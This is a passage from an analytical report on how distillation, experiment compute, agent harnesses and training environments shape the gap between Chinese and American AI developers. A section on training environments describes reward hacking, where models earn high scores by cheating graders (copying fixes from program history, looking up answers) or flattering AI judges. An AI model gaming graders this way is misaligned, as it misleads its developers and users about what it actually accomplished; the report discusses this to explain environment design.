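Total compute may also be the wrong quantity to compare. Developers divide their chips between research and serving customers, and only the research share makes the next model better. If the American leader spends 60% of its compute on customers and the Chinese follower spends 40%, a tenfold gap in total compute is only a 6.7× gap in research compute, which predicts a lag of 6 to 9 months. We don't know the actual shares. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which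 suggests that the Chinese firms have fewer customers. But they also charge less, so they may use more compute per dollar of revenue.

Even if a tenfold compute gap is enough to explain the Chinese developers' lag, it may not be the cause. Some developers with plenty of chips also lag, so something other than compute must be holding them back. The same thing could be slowing the Chinese developers, and the match between their lag and a tenfold gap could be a coincidence.

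The most serious problem is that the calculation treats Chinese developers as independent of American ones. If they have been learning from American models, they have had a source of improvement besides their own chips and ideas.

### Distillation as a substitute for design knowledge

To distill a model, a developer collects a large set of questions, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It usually discards wrong or badly written answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the teacher's answers word by word, as it would train on any other text.

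Distillation can take the place of design knowledge, because the student's developer gets the results of the teacher's training method without needing to know the method. In reinforcement learning, a model has to discover good reasoning by trial and error, and a long attempt may be graded only as right or wrong. A teacher's answer, however, shows every step of an attempt that worked.

DeepSeek's R1 paper is the clearest public demonstration of this. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, without further reinforcement learning on any of them.

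| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model more than four times the size of the 7-billion-parameter student. That model scored 47.0% in mathematics, and the student beat it. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen specialized in mathematics, which helped them on that test. The largest student still scored below R1 on both tests, and increasing the size from 14 to 32 billion parameters brought only small gains.

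Distillation also takes little money or compute, at least when counted on its own. If the 800,000 answers average 5,000 tokens each, they total 4 billion tokens, which would cost about $14,000 to generate at V4's list price of $3.48 per million output tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the earlier approximation, or about 1/4,000 of the compute used to pre-train V3.

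However, the student was already a capable model before it saw any of R1's answers. Alibaba reports pre-training this generation of Qwen on 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter version comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as V3. Distillation replaced the compute-intensive search for good reasoning, but not pre-training. This helps explain why Epoch AI estimates only a several-fold overall saving, far below the factor of thousands that the last stage alone would suggest.

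Each answer from a closed model is also less useful for training another model than the R1 answers DeepSeek used, because American companies generally show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. These companies can also close the accounts of customers who seem to be collecting training data.

### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the account is accurate, a trailing developer can begin learning from a better model almost immediately after its release.

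The numbers are not evidence that distillation explains most of what these companies achieved. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges, less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to train the Qwen models, yet CAISI rated its next model the best in China. Exchanges can differ in value, though. A developer might get more from each exchange by using Claude to grade its own model's attempts than by copying answers. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls, so it has commercial and political reasons to attribute their progress to copying.

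The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later made a similar accusation. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, he said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model. The article argues that K3's poor results in hacking support him, because a distilled model should be weakest where the original refuses to answer, and American developers block many requests to write attacks. But this is weak evidence, because a company that had never spent much effort on hacking would produce the same results.

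Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, came out in June, at most about six weeks before K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of K3's training, but could hardly have used them in pre-training, which came earlier. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

In September, federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts replied that efficiency also helped explain the companies' progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*). DeepSeek had said that it did not deliberately include other models' outputs in V3's training data. Both sides may be partly right, because DeepSeek's published methods do save compute, and a developer that uses them can still distill a competitor's model.

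The meaning of the lag depends on how much distillation has helped the followers. Suppose it has tripled their effective compute. With a tenfold shortage of chips, they should then be only 3.3× behind, a lag of four to six months. CAISI's eight-month lag implies a gap of 5× to 12×. Worse ideas, worse data or less engineering skill could account for the remaining factor of 1.6 to 3.5. In that case, distillation has been masking a shortage that answers to design questions might partly fill.

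A successful crackdown on distillation would then make such design answers more valuable. Losing a threefold saving in compute would set the followers back another four to five months, and a design answer that tripled their effective compute would make up for that. While they can still distill, the same answer might add to what they learn from American models, or it might just teach them a method whose results they already copy.

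## The compute needed to test an idea

A developer that receives a design answer still needs compute to test whether the described method works in its own models. At the three companies with usable figures, experiments and other research take several times as much of the computing budget as the final training runs. A chip shortage therefore slows the search for better methods and limits the size of the finished model. But an answer reliable enough to replace experiments would ease the shortage by freeing chips for training.

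### Why small tests mislead

A page is enough to describe a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, but finding out whether it beats AdamW, the usual choice, takes much more work. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Inventors of new optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. A developer that tested only the smallest size would expect to save 29% of its compute, but would save 9% at 1.2 billion parameters and perhaps nothing at the size of DeepSeek's V3.

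A good method can also show little benefit in small tests. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, came out in 2019. According to Henry Josephson's guest essay for Epoch AI, the method's inventors tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so few people saw the benefit until models grew. Josephson's team also tried several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Combining three methods that help at every size cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Methods that depend on scale brought little benefit or made the small model worse. However, the team tested only one size and relied on other people's papers for evidence about larger models.

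Developers therefore try a promising method on a series of larger and larger models and check that the gain holds. DeepSeek's cluster took 54 days to pre-train V3, so a trial with 1% of that compute would have occupied the whole cluster for 13 hours, and a trial with 10% for over five days. Wen and colleagues found that the best settings for one optimizer may be poor for another, so a fair comparison needs several trials. Testing a single idea with five trials at 10% would take 27 days, half as long as pre-training V3.

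### How much of the budget goes to experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
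| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and a guess at how efficiently the chips ran.

The OpenAI figures are rougher. Epoch AI took the total from documents OpenAI had shown investors before the year was over. For the largest model, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Its low assumptions together give a cost of about $130 million, and its high ones give $1.2 billion.

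The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. Chips sit idle more often during research than during final runs, because jobs fail and people have to debug them, so final runs account for a larger share of the computing work than of the spending. Even so, final runs would have to cost several times the estimate to make up most of OpenAI's R&D budget.

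MiniMax may spend a larger share on final runs because it copies the leaders. But Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's depends on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the research behind those models, which Denain and Wu could not remove.

The sums have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. In 2024, about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending, including the compute used to serve users, went to R&D other than final training runs. The same share of $50 billion would be about $33 billion, though OpenAI may now use a larger share of its chips to serve customers.

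### What past innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much compute new methods require, which companies' research budgets don't show. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

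| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments | Time to repeat them on V3's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 51 seconds |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 13 minutes |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 37 hours |
| DeepSeek's attention compression | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | 55 hours |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 5.7 days |

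Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to test. Most of them are faster ways to get exactly the same result, so a few training steps were enough to check them. But some of them required a lot of hardware. For example, tests of one method for spreading a model over many machines used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

Among the other innovations, the compute used in development grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

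Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. This may change as innovations require more compute. If the trends continue, the median innovation that takes significant compute will need about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. V3's cluster could do that much work in 15 days, while a university with 256 of the same chips would need about four months.

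These estimates leave out failed experiments, unpublished preliminary work and most later tests on larger models. This hardly matters for the transformer, because V3's cluster could repeat all of the unpublished work in about an hour and a half even if it had taken a hundred times as much compute as the published experiments. For multi-token prediction, unpublished work that took only ten times as much compute as the published experiments would keep the cluster busy for 57 days, longer than pre-training V3. The estimates can also overstate the compute needed, because researchers who had less would probably have used it more carefully.

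The count also gives every innovation equal weight. Because the most valuable ones depended on scale, Josephson expects restrictions on hardware to slow the discovery of the next ones. The transformer fits both accounts, since it took only a few chips to invent but much larger runs to prove. A small group may have enough compute for the experiments that suggest a method, but not for the ones that confirm it at scale. A predictor's answer could supply that confirmation.

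### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully and learn more from each. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm cuts its use of one input relative to another when the first input's relative price rises by 1%. In the bakery, flour could not replace the oven, so σ was zero. A restaurant that can cook most dishes in either butter or oil has a high σ. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

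Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to AI research. They combine research compute K and labor L into a single quantity of research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). To see what σ does, suppose γ is one half and a company adds researchers without adding chips. Its research effort then grows as follows:

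| σ | With 10× the labor | With 100× the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.7× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (how easily one can replace the other) is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of research, however many researchers are added. One estimate of the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of good ideas would speed it up less than sixfold without more compute.

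Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used headcounts from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and rental prices for chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies spent a rising share of their budgets on it. That share should have fallen if labor and compute were complements. The resulting estimate, σ = 2.58, suggests that the two are strong substitutes.

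Their other model starts from the idea that researchers need experiments close in size to the models they intend to build. It replaces compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

E = x × K_res / K_train

K_res is research compute and K_train is the compute used for training models. If the two are equal, the company can run one full-size experiment, or 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. The factor x is 1 if only full-size experiments are informative, and 1,000 if the small ones are just as good. Because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would for an input they couldn't replace. This model estimates the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments, σ, at −0.10. The theory rules out negative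 values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor and experiments are perfect complements.

The data are not enough to determine which model is right. Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct measure. But the near-frontier model rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong. The raw-compute estimate is also uncertain, since a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

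Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments matter so much. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer such experiments have been possible, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now call a test on hundreds of H100s small. Such tests may be large enough to reveal methods that depend on scale, but few outsiders can afford them.

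Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on substitution inconclusive. Tadepalli's model of whether AI research could accelerate itself counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments. An acceleration happened in 49% of its simulations, but that figure doesn't account for how much a lack of experiments would slow it.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute. With that share, in the intermediate case where σ is 1, and if companies divide their money efficiently, doubling labor alone would raise research effort by 26%, while doubling compute alone would raise it by 59%.

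Ho and Whitfill want to measure the effect directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each can improve an algorithm. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labor and compute, and suggest using AI labor to make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

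### How an answer could take the place of an experiment

So far, this report has counted design answers as extra research labor. If experiments and labor are perfect complements, more design ideas don't help a developer that can't test them. But a reliable prediction of whether a method will work replaces the test, so it would be most valuable in that same case. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model, a predictor that could tell which small results would carry over to large models would raise x. If developers could learn as much from trials at 1% of full size as they now do from trials at 10%, they could run ten times as many with the same compute.

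Language models can already predict, to a limited extent, which research ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picked the better of two unpublished ideas 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Researchers can also train models for this task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) provides 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results.

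A harder test is to predict the size of an improvement. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares in New York, and ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models tested, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects, which makes them less useful for finding breakthroughs.

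Language models are much better at predicting which changes will work best when they have records of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 results that had taken about 172,000 H100-hours to produce. They gave language models some of these records and asked the models to rank changes they had not seen. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, the weakest of 13 predictors with records did better than the strongest without them. Records from other projects also helped. On average over five projects, they roughly halved the gap between the best of the 3 experiments a predictor chose to run and the best of all 16 candidates.

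A leading laboratory has far more of these records than a small rival. A predictor trained on them could pass on some of the benefit of the laboratory's experiments without revealing any single result. However, the pre-training experiments used models with only 100 to 190 million parameters. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a predictor can predict that a gain like the optimizers' will fade in a model a thousand times larger, which is what a developer would most like to know.

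### How much compute the answers could free

Suppose a developer spends 70% of its R&D compute on experiments and 30% on the final training run. If a predictor's answers let it skip half of the experiments, it saves 35% of the budget. The final run can then grow from 30% to 65%, or by a factor of about 2.2. In general, if s is the share that goes to experiments and h is the fraction of them that the answers replace, the final run grows by a factor of

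1 + hs / (1 − s)

| Share spent on experiments | 5% of experiments replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.1× | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| 90% | 1.5× | 3.3× | 5.5× |

The 90% row is close to OpenAI's spending in 2024, but it overstates how much OpenAI could have saved by having the answers, because not all of that money went to experiments. Developers that experiment more would gain more from having the answers, so a leader could benefit more than a follower that mostly copies.

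If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of 12 to 40 a year, a factor of 2.2 equals about two and a half to four months of growth. The developer could also use the gain to finish sooner, in six and a half months instead of ten if it would have spent seven on experiments and three on training. Or it could use the freed chips to test more ideas, which might be a better use of them than a larger final run.

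All of this assumes that the developer trusts the answers enough to skip the trials. Suppose a trial uses 10% as much compute as the final run and would reliably expose a bad method. If a bad method would ruin the final run, the trial is worth running whenever the chance of failure is above 10%. If it would waste only half of the run's value, the threshold is 20%. Opus 5.5 was wrong about the direction of changes 18% of the time. A predictor with that error rate would be good enough to replace the trial in the second case but not in the first.

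A developer that adopts many methods at once needs stronger evidence for each one. If each of ten new methods has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 60%. Raising that to about 90% requires a 99% chance for each method. The methods may also interfere with one another, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined changes to the transformer. A careful developer would therefore still run at least one fairly large trial of the whole design.

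A less reliable predictor can still save compute if a developer uses it to choose which of many ideas to test. Testing 3 candidates out of 16 takes 81% less compute than testing them all, if every trial uses the same amount, and the developer misses only the good ideas that the predictor ranked too low.

Developers would still need experiments to find good settings, look for bugs and check that a large cluster works reliably. A predictor might suggest settings, but the best ones depend on the developer's own data, hardware and other methods. If half of a developer's experiments serve these purposes, even a perfect predictor of which methods work could replace only the other half.

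The number of answers matters even more. Suppose the developer is investigating 40 design questions that take equal compute to answer, and someone leaks it the answer to one. It saves a fortieth of its experiments, or 1.75% of its budget, and its final run grows by about 6%. For the final run to grow by the factor of 2.2, the developer would need answers to 20 of the 40 questions. It is much more likely to get that many if it can query the predictor directly than if it depends on leaks. A leak of a complete, tested recipe is an exception, because it would answer most of the questions at once.

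## The software around the model and the tasks it trains on

To build an agent, a rival with a complete recipe for pre-training still needs a harness, which lets the model use a computer, and further training that teaches the model to finish long tasks. A basic harness is easy to copy, but the training is much harder because it takes thousands of simulated tasks that somebody has to build and check.

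### How a harness works

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a calendar program. A language model only produces text, so it can't open the program's files by itself. Instead, it writes a command that would list them. The harness finds the command in the model's reply, runs it and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the list, writes a command to open the most relevant file, and continues in this way until it declares the bug fixed or reaches a spending limit. In outline, the whole harness is:

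```
history = instructions + task
repeat until the model declares the task finished:
    reply   = model(history)
    command = find_command(reply)
    result  = run(command)
    history = history + reply + result
```

A real harness need not be much longer. The core loop of mini-SWE-agent, a public coding agent, takes 100 lines, according to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025). The agent's only tool is bash, a standard command line, and it extracts commands from the model's ordinary text. The connection to the model, the working environment and the starting script take a little more code, according to the project's page, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this harness solved 74% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs. SWE-bench also uses it to compare language models under the same simple conditions.

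A rival would learn nothing new from a predictor's explanation of this loop, but the predictor could still suggest improvements, some of which can be explained in a sentence. For example, the mini-SWE-agent project reports that switching at random between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 improves performance. Anyone who can pay for both models can do this immediately, without training anything.

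### How much a better harness adds

Some of the largest published differences between harnesses come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and goal itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one treats every company's model alike and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The adapted one uses features OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

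OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize published more detail for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it ran at several reasoning effort settings. These settings control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
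|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The model did better with the adapted harness at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. It was also about 3.7 times as fast, and it used about half as many tokens on the games it solved with both harnesses.

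The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released less than two months before GPT-6 Astra, scored 7.8% with the standard harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from a better model. The older model couldn't have reached the top score with the adapted harness either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

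OpenAI looked at why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so much of the measured gain comes from removing a handicap that the standard harness had imposed. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, and it now reports both scores.

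A rival would learn little from hearing about these two features, because OpenAI describes them publicly and recommends them to its customers. They would probably also help a model less if it hadn't trained with them. In ARC Prize's *Results*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't identify the harness behind each score, so a poor harness may partly explain the low one. But even if a better harness tripled DeepSeek's score, it would still be below 18%. More chips aren't enough either, since xAI has a very large stock of them and its Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%.

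For coding, an elaborate harness may add much less. According to the project page *mini-swe-agent*, the 100-line agent beats two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a test called DeepSWE. This is weak evidence because the project is announcing results for its own product. Still, the claim is plausible, since a coding model can do almost anything it needs from a command line. Commercial harnesses also do things that these tests don't reward, such as asking the user for permission before a risky step.

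Some harness improvements save time instead of raising scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and an updated Codex harness together finish web-browsing tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, but it does not separate the model's effect from the harness's.

Strong models can also build parts of their own harness. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, added the rules of combat, modeled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A person would once have had to design such tools in advance, so advice about which tools to include is less useful to a developer whose model can invent them.

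Weaker models may gain more from good harness design. ARC Prize (2026) gave first prize in a mid-year contest to Tufa Labs, which paired a small open model with a harness that turns each game into a programming problem. The contest rewarded open-source entries, so other small groups can now use the same design.

### The Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, as it confirmed to Fortune (Nolan, 2026). A new release had included an internal debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data (TechSpot, 2026).

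The code had about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, roughly 5,000 times the length of mini-SWE-agent's loop. *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had copied it more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it, and describes possible future features that the code revealed.

The leaked code showed competitors how Anthropic coordinates its agent's work and what the company might release next, but it did not include the model's parameters or the tasks Anthropic had trained the model on. VentureBeat (2026) called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property", though nobody has published a measurement of how much any rival improved as a result.

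Anthropic's code was probably of modest benefit to developers trying to build a more capable model. Working harnesses were already public, and OpenAI notes that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model's features and quirks. A rival would have to test which of Anthropic's choices suited its own model. A company that wanted to sell a similar product could have gained more, because the half a million lines of code show how Anthropic handled many small details of interfaces and error handling.

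A developer also doesn't need its own model to build an agent. In OpenAI's announcement, a customer says it is adding GPT-6 Astra to the harness of its coding agent, Devin, on the model's release day. A group with almost no chips could do the same with any model for sale. A harness design is directly useful to such a group, but the group still depends on the model's seller, which can withdraw access.

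### What a training environment contains

Early reasoning models learned from mathematics and coding problems, which are easy to score, but a model learning office work needs an environment to practice in.

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published in an Epoch AI newsletter the results of their interviews with 18 people who build or use training environments. A training environment consists of the actions a model can take and the software and data that those actions affect. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which checks whether the model succeeded. For example, an environment might be a copy of Excel with realistic data. One task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a correct table. The same copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. For coding, however, developers often prepare a separate environment for each task, because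 it takes little work to load a program as it stood before someone fixed a bug.

The tasks have to be the right difficulty for the model. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail or all succeed, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

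This makes a leader's tasks less useful to a follower. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%

If a weaker model succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the chance that a group of attempts includes a success falls to 6%. A rival that obtained the leader's hardest tasks would use most of its compute on groups of attempts from which its model learned nothing. It would first need easier tasks that build up the same skills.

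### How models exploit bad scoring

Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, as the most important quality of an environment. For example, a coding model might look up the solution online, or copy the real fix from the program's later history if the builders forgot to delete it. One founder said that checking a task against such tricks takes "many many iterations".

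Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to cheating. If a model solves a task honestly in 30% of its attempts and cheats successfully in 1%, about 3% of its rewards go to cheating. If it solves the task honestly in only 2% of attempts and still cheats successfully in 1%, the share rises to a third. Training reinforces each successful cheat as much as an honest solution, because the grader rewards both equally.

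Many useful tasks also have no simple test of success. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is much better designed, and a request for a presentation has no single right answer. Developers can use another language model to judge the results, usually against a list of criteria. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), a talk by a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, covers this method, criteria found through web searches, and scoring based on real changes to code.

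A model may then learn to please the judge. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even when that isn't what the user wanted. He bases this impression on using the model and reading other people's reactions, so it doesn't establish what happened in training, though one would expect this fault in a model trained on flawed judges.

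### What environments cost and who builds them

Barber and Denain collected these approximate prices, including two estimates from other firms:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software engineering task | $20,000 |
| Compute used in training on one task | $2,400 |

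The compute figure comes from Mechanize, a startup that builds environments. If it is right, training on a typical task costs more than the task itself, and compute makes up 55% to 92% of the combined cost over the usual range of prices.

A set of 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $5 million, and training on them would take another $12 million of compute. MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, could afford that, but most universities couldn't. The $1,000 price is for tasks that the supplier can also sell to other customers. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so a developer that wants tasks its competitors lack would pay $20 million to $25 million for the set.

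Specialized startups build many of the environments. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor also supply them, and their main advantage is finding people quickly to write tasks. Leading laboratories increasingly build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Some also work with the companies whose products their agents will use. OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe, for example, and Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Other companies resist, such as Amazon, which has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

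Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on all kinds of data in the billions. Compute is still the larger expense. When Barber and Denain wrote, OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026.

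But spending shares alone don't show which input is scarce. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of SemiAnalysis, attribute the major recent gains in capability to using more compute for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain argue that much of this compute would be wasted without enough good tasks, and call the supply of tasks a key bottleneck. More money doesn't remove that bottleneck quickly. One founder said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality. Another said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard.

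### What a design answer could supply

A developer could use a predictor to decide what to build. It might lead the developer to avoid adding more mathematics tasks, which one founder said are easy to create but teach skills that don't carry over well to other work. The developer could also use it to choose a mix of difficulties, design a grader, or list the ways a model is likely to cheat. This help could be worth a lot of money. If 30% of the 5,000 tasks had faulty graders, the developer would spend $3.6 million of compute teaching its model partly the wrong things.

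The developer would still need the tasks, the compute to train on them, and the ability to run reinforcement learning at a large scale, which not everyone can do well. One founder said that trailing laboratories are more interested in using environments to produce examples of successful work, which their models then learn to imitate. This is easier because one good example is enough to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning needs many attempts with different results. Knowing how to score attempts would be less useful to a developer that trains this way, although it would still need to pick out the good examples.

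Usage data is even harder to replace with a predictor's answers. A predictor might guess what office workers want from an agent, but it wouldn't have the records of what they did. A company with many customers can see what they ask its agent to do, where it fails, and when people give up or correct it, and can turn those failures into new training tasks. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a coding tool and can build tasks from its users' work. Cursor is not among the largest developers, so this advantage goes to companies with popular products, which may not be the ones with the most chips.

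### When AI builds the environments

Advice is hard to separate from working tasks, because an environment is software and a language model can write software. A predictor that could write a correct environment on request would be supplying a working task rather than advice about it. A rival could also have an ordinary coding agent write the environment, including an agent it rents from a leading builder.

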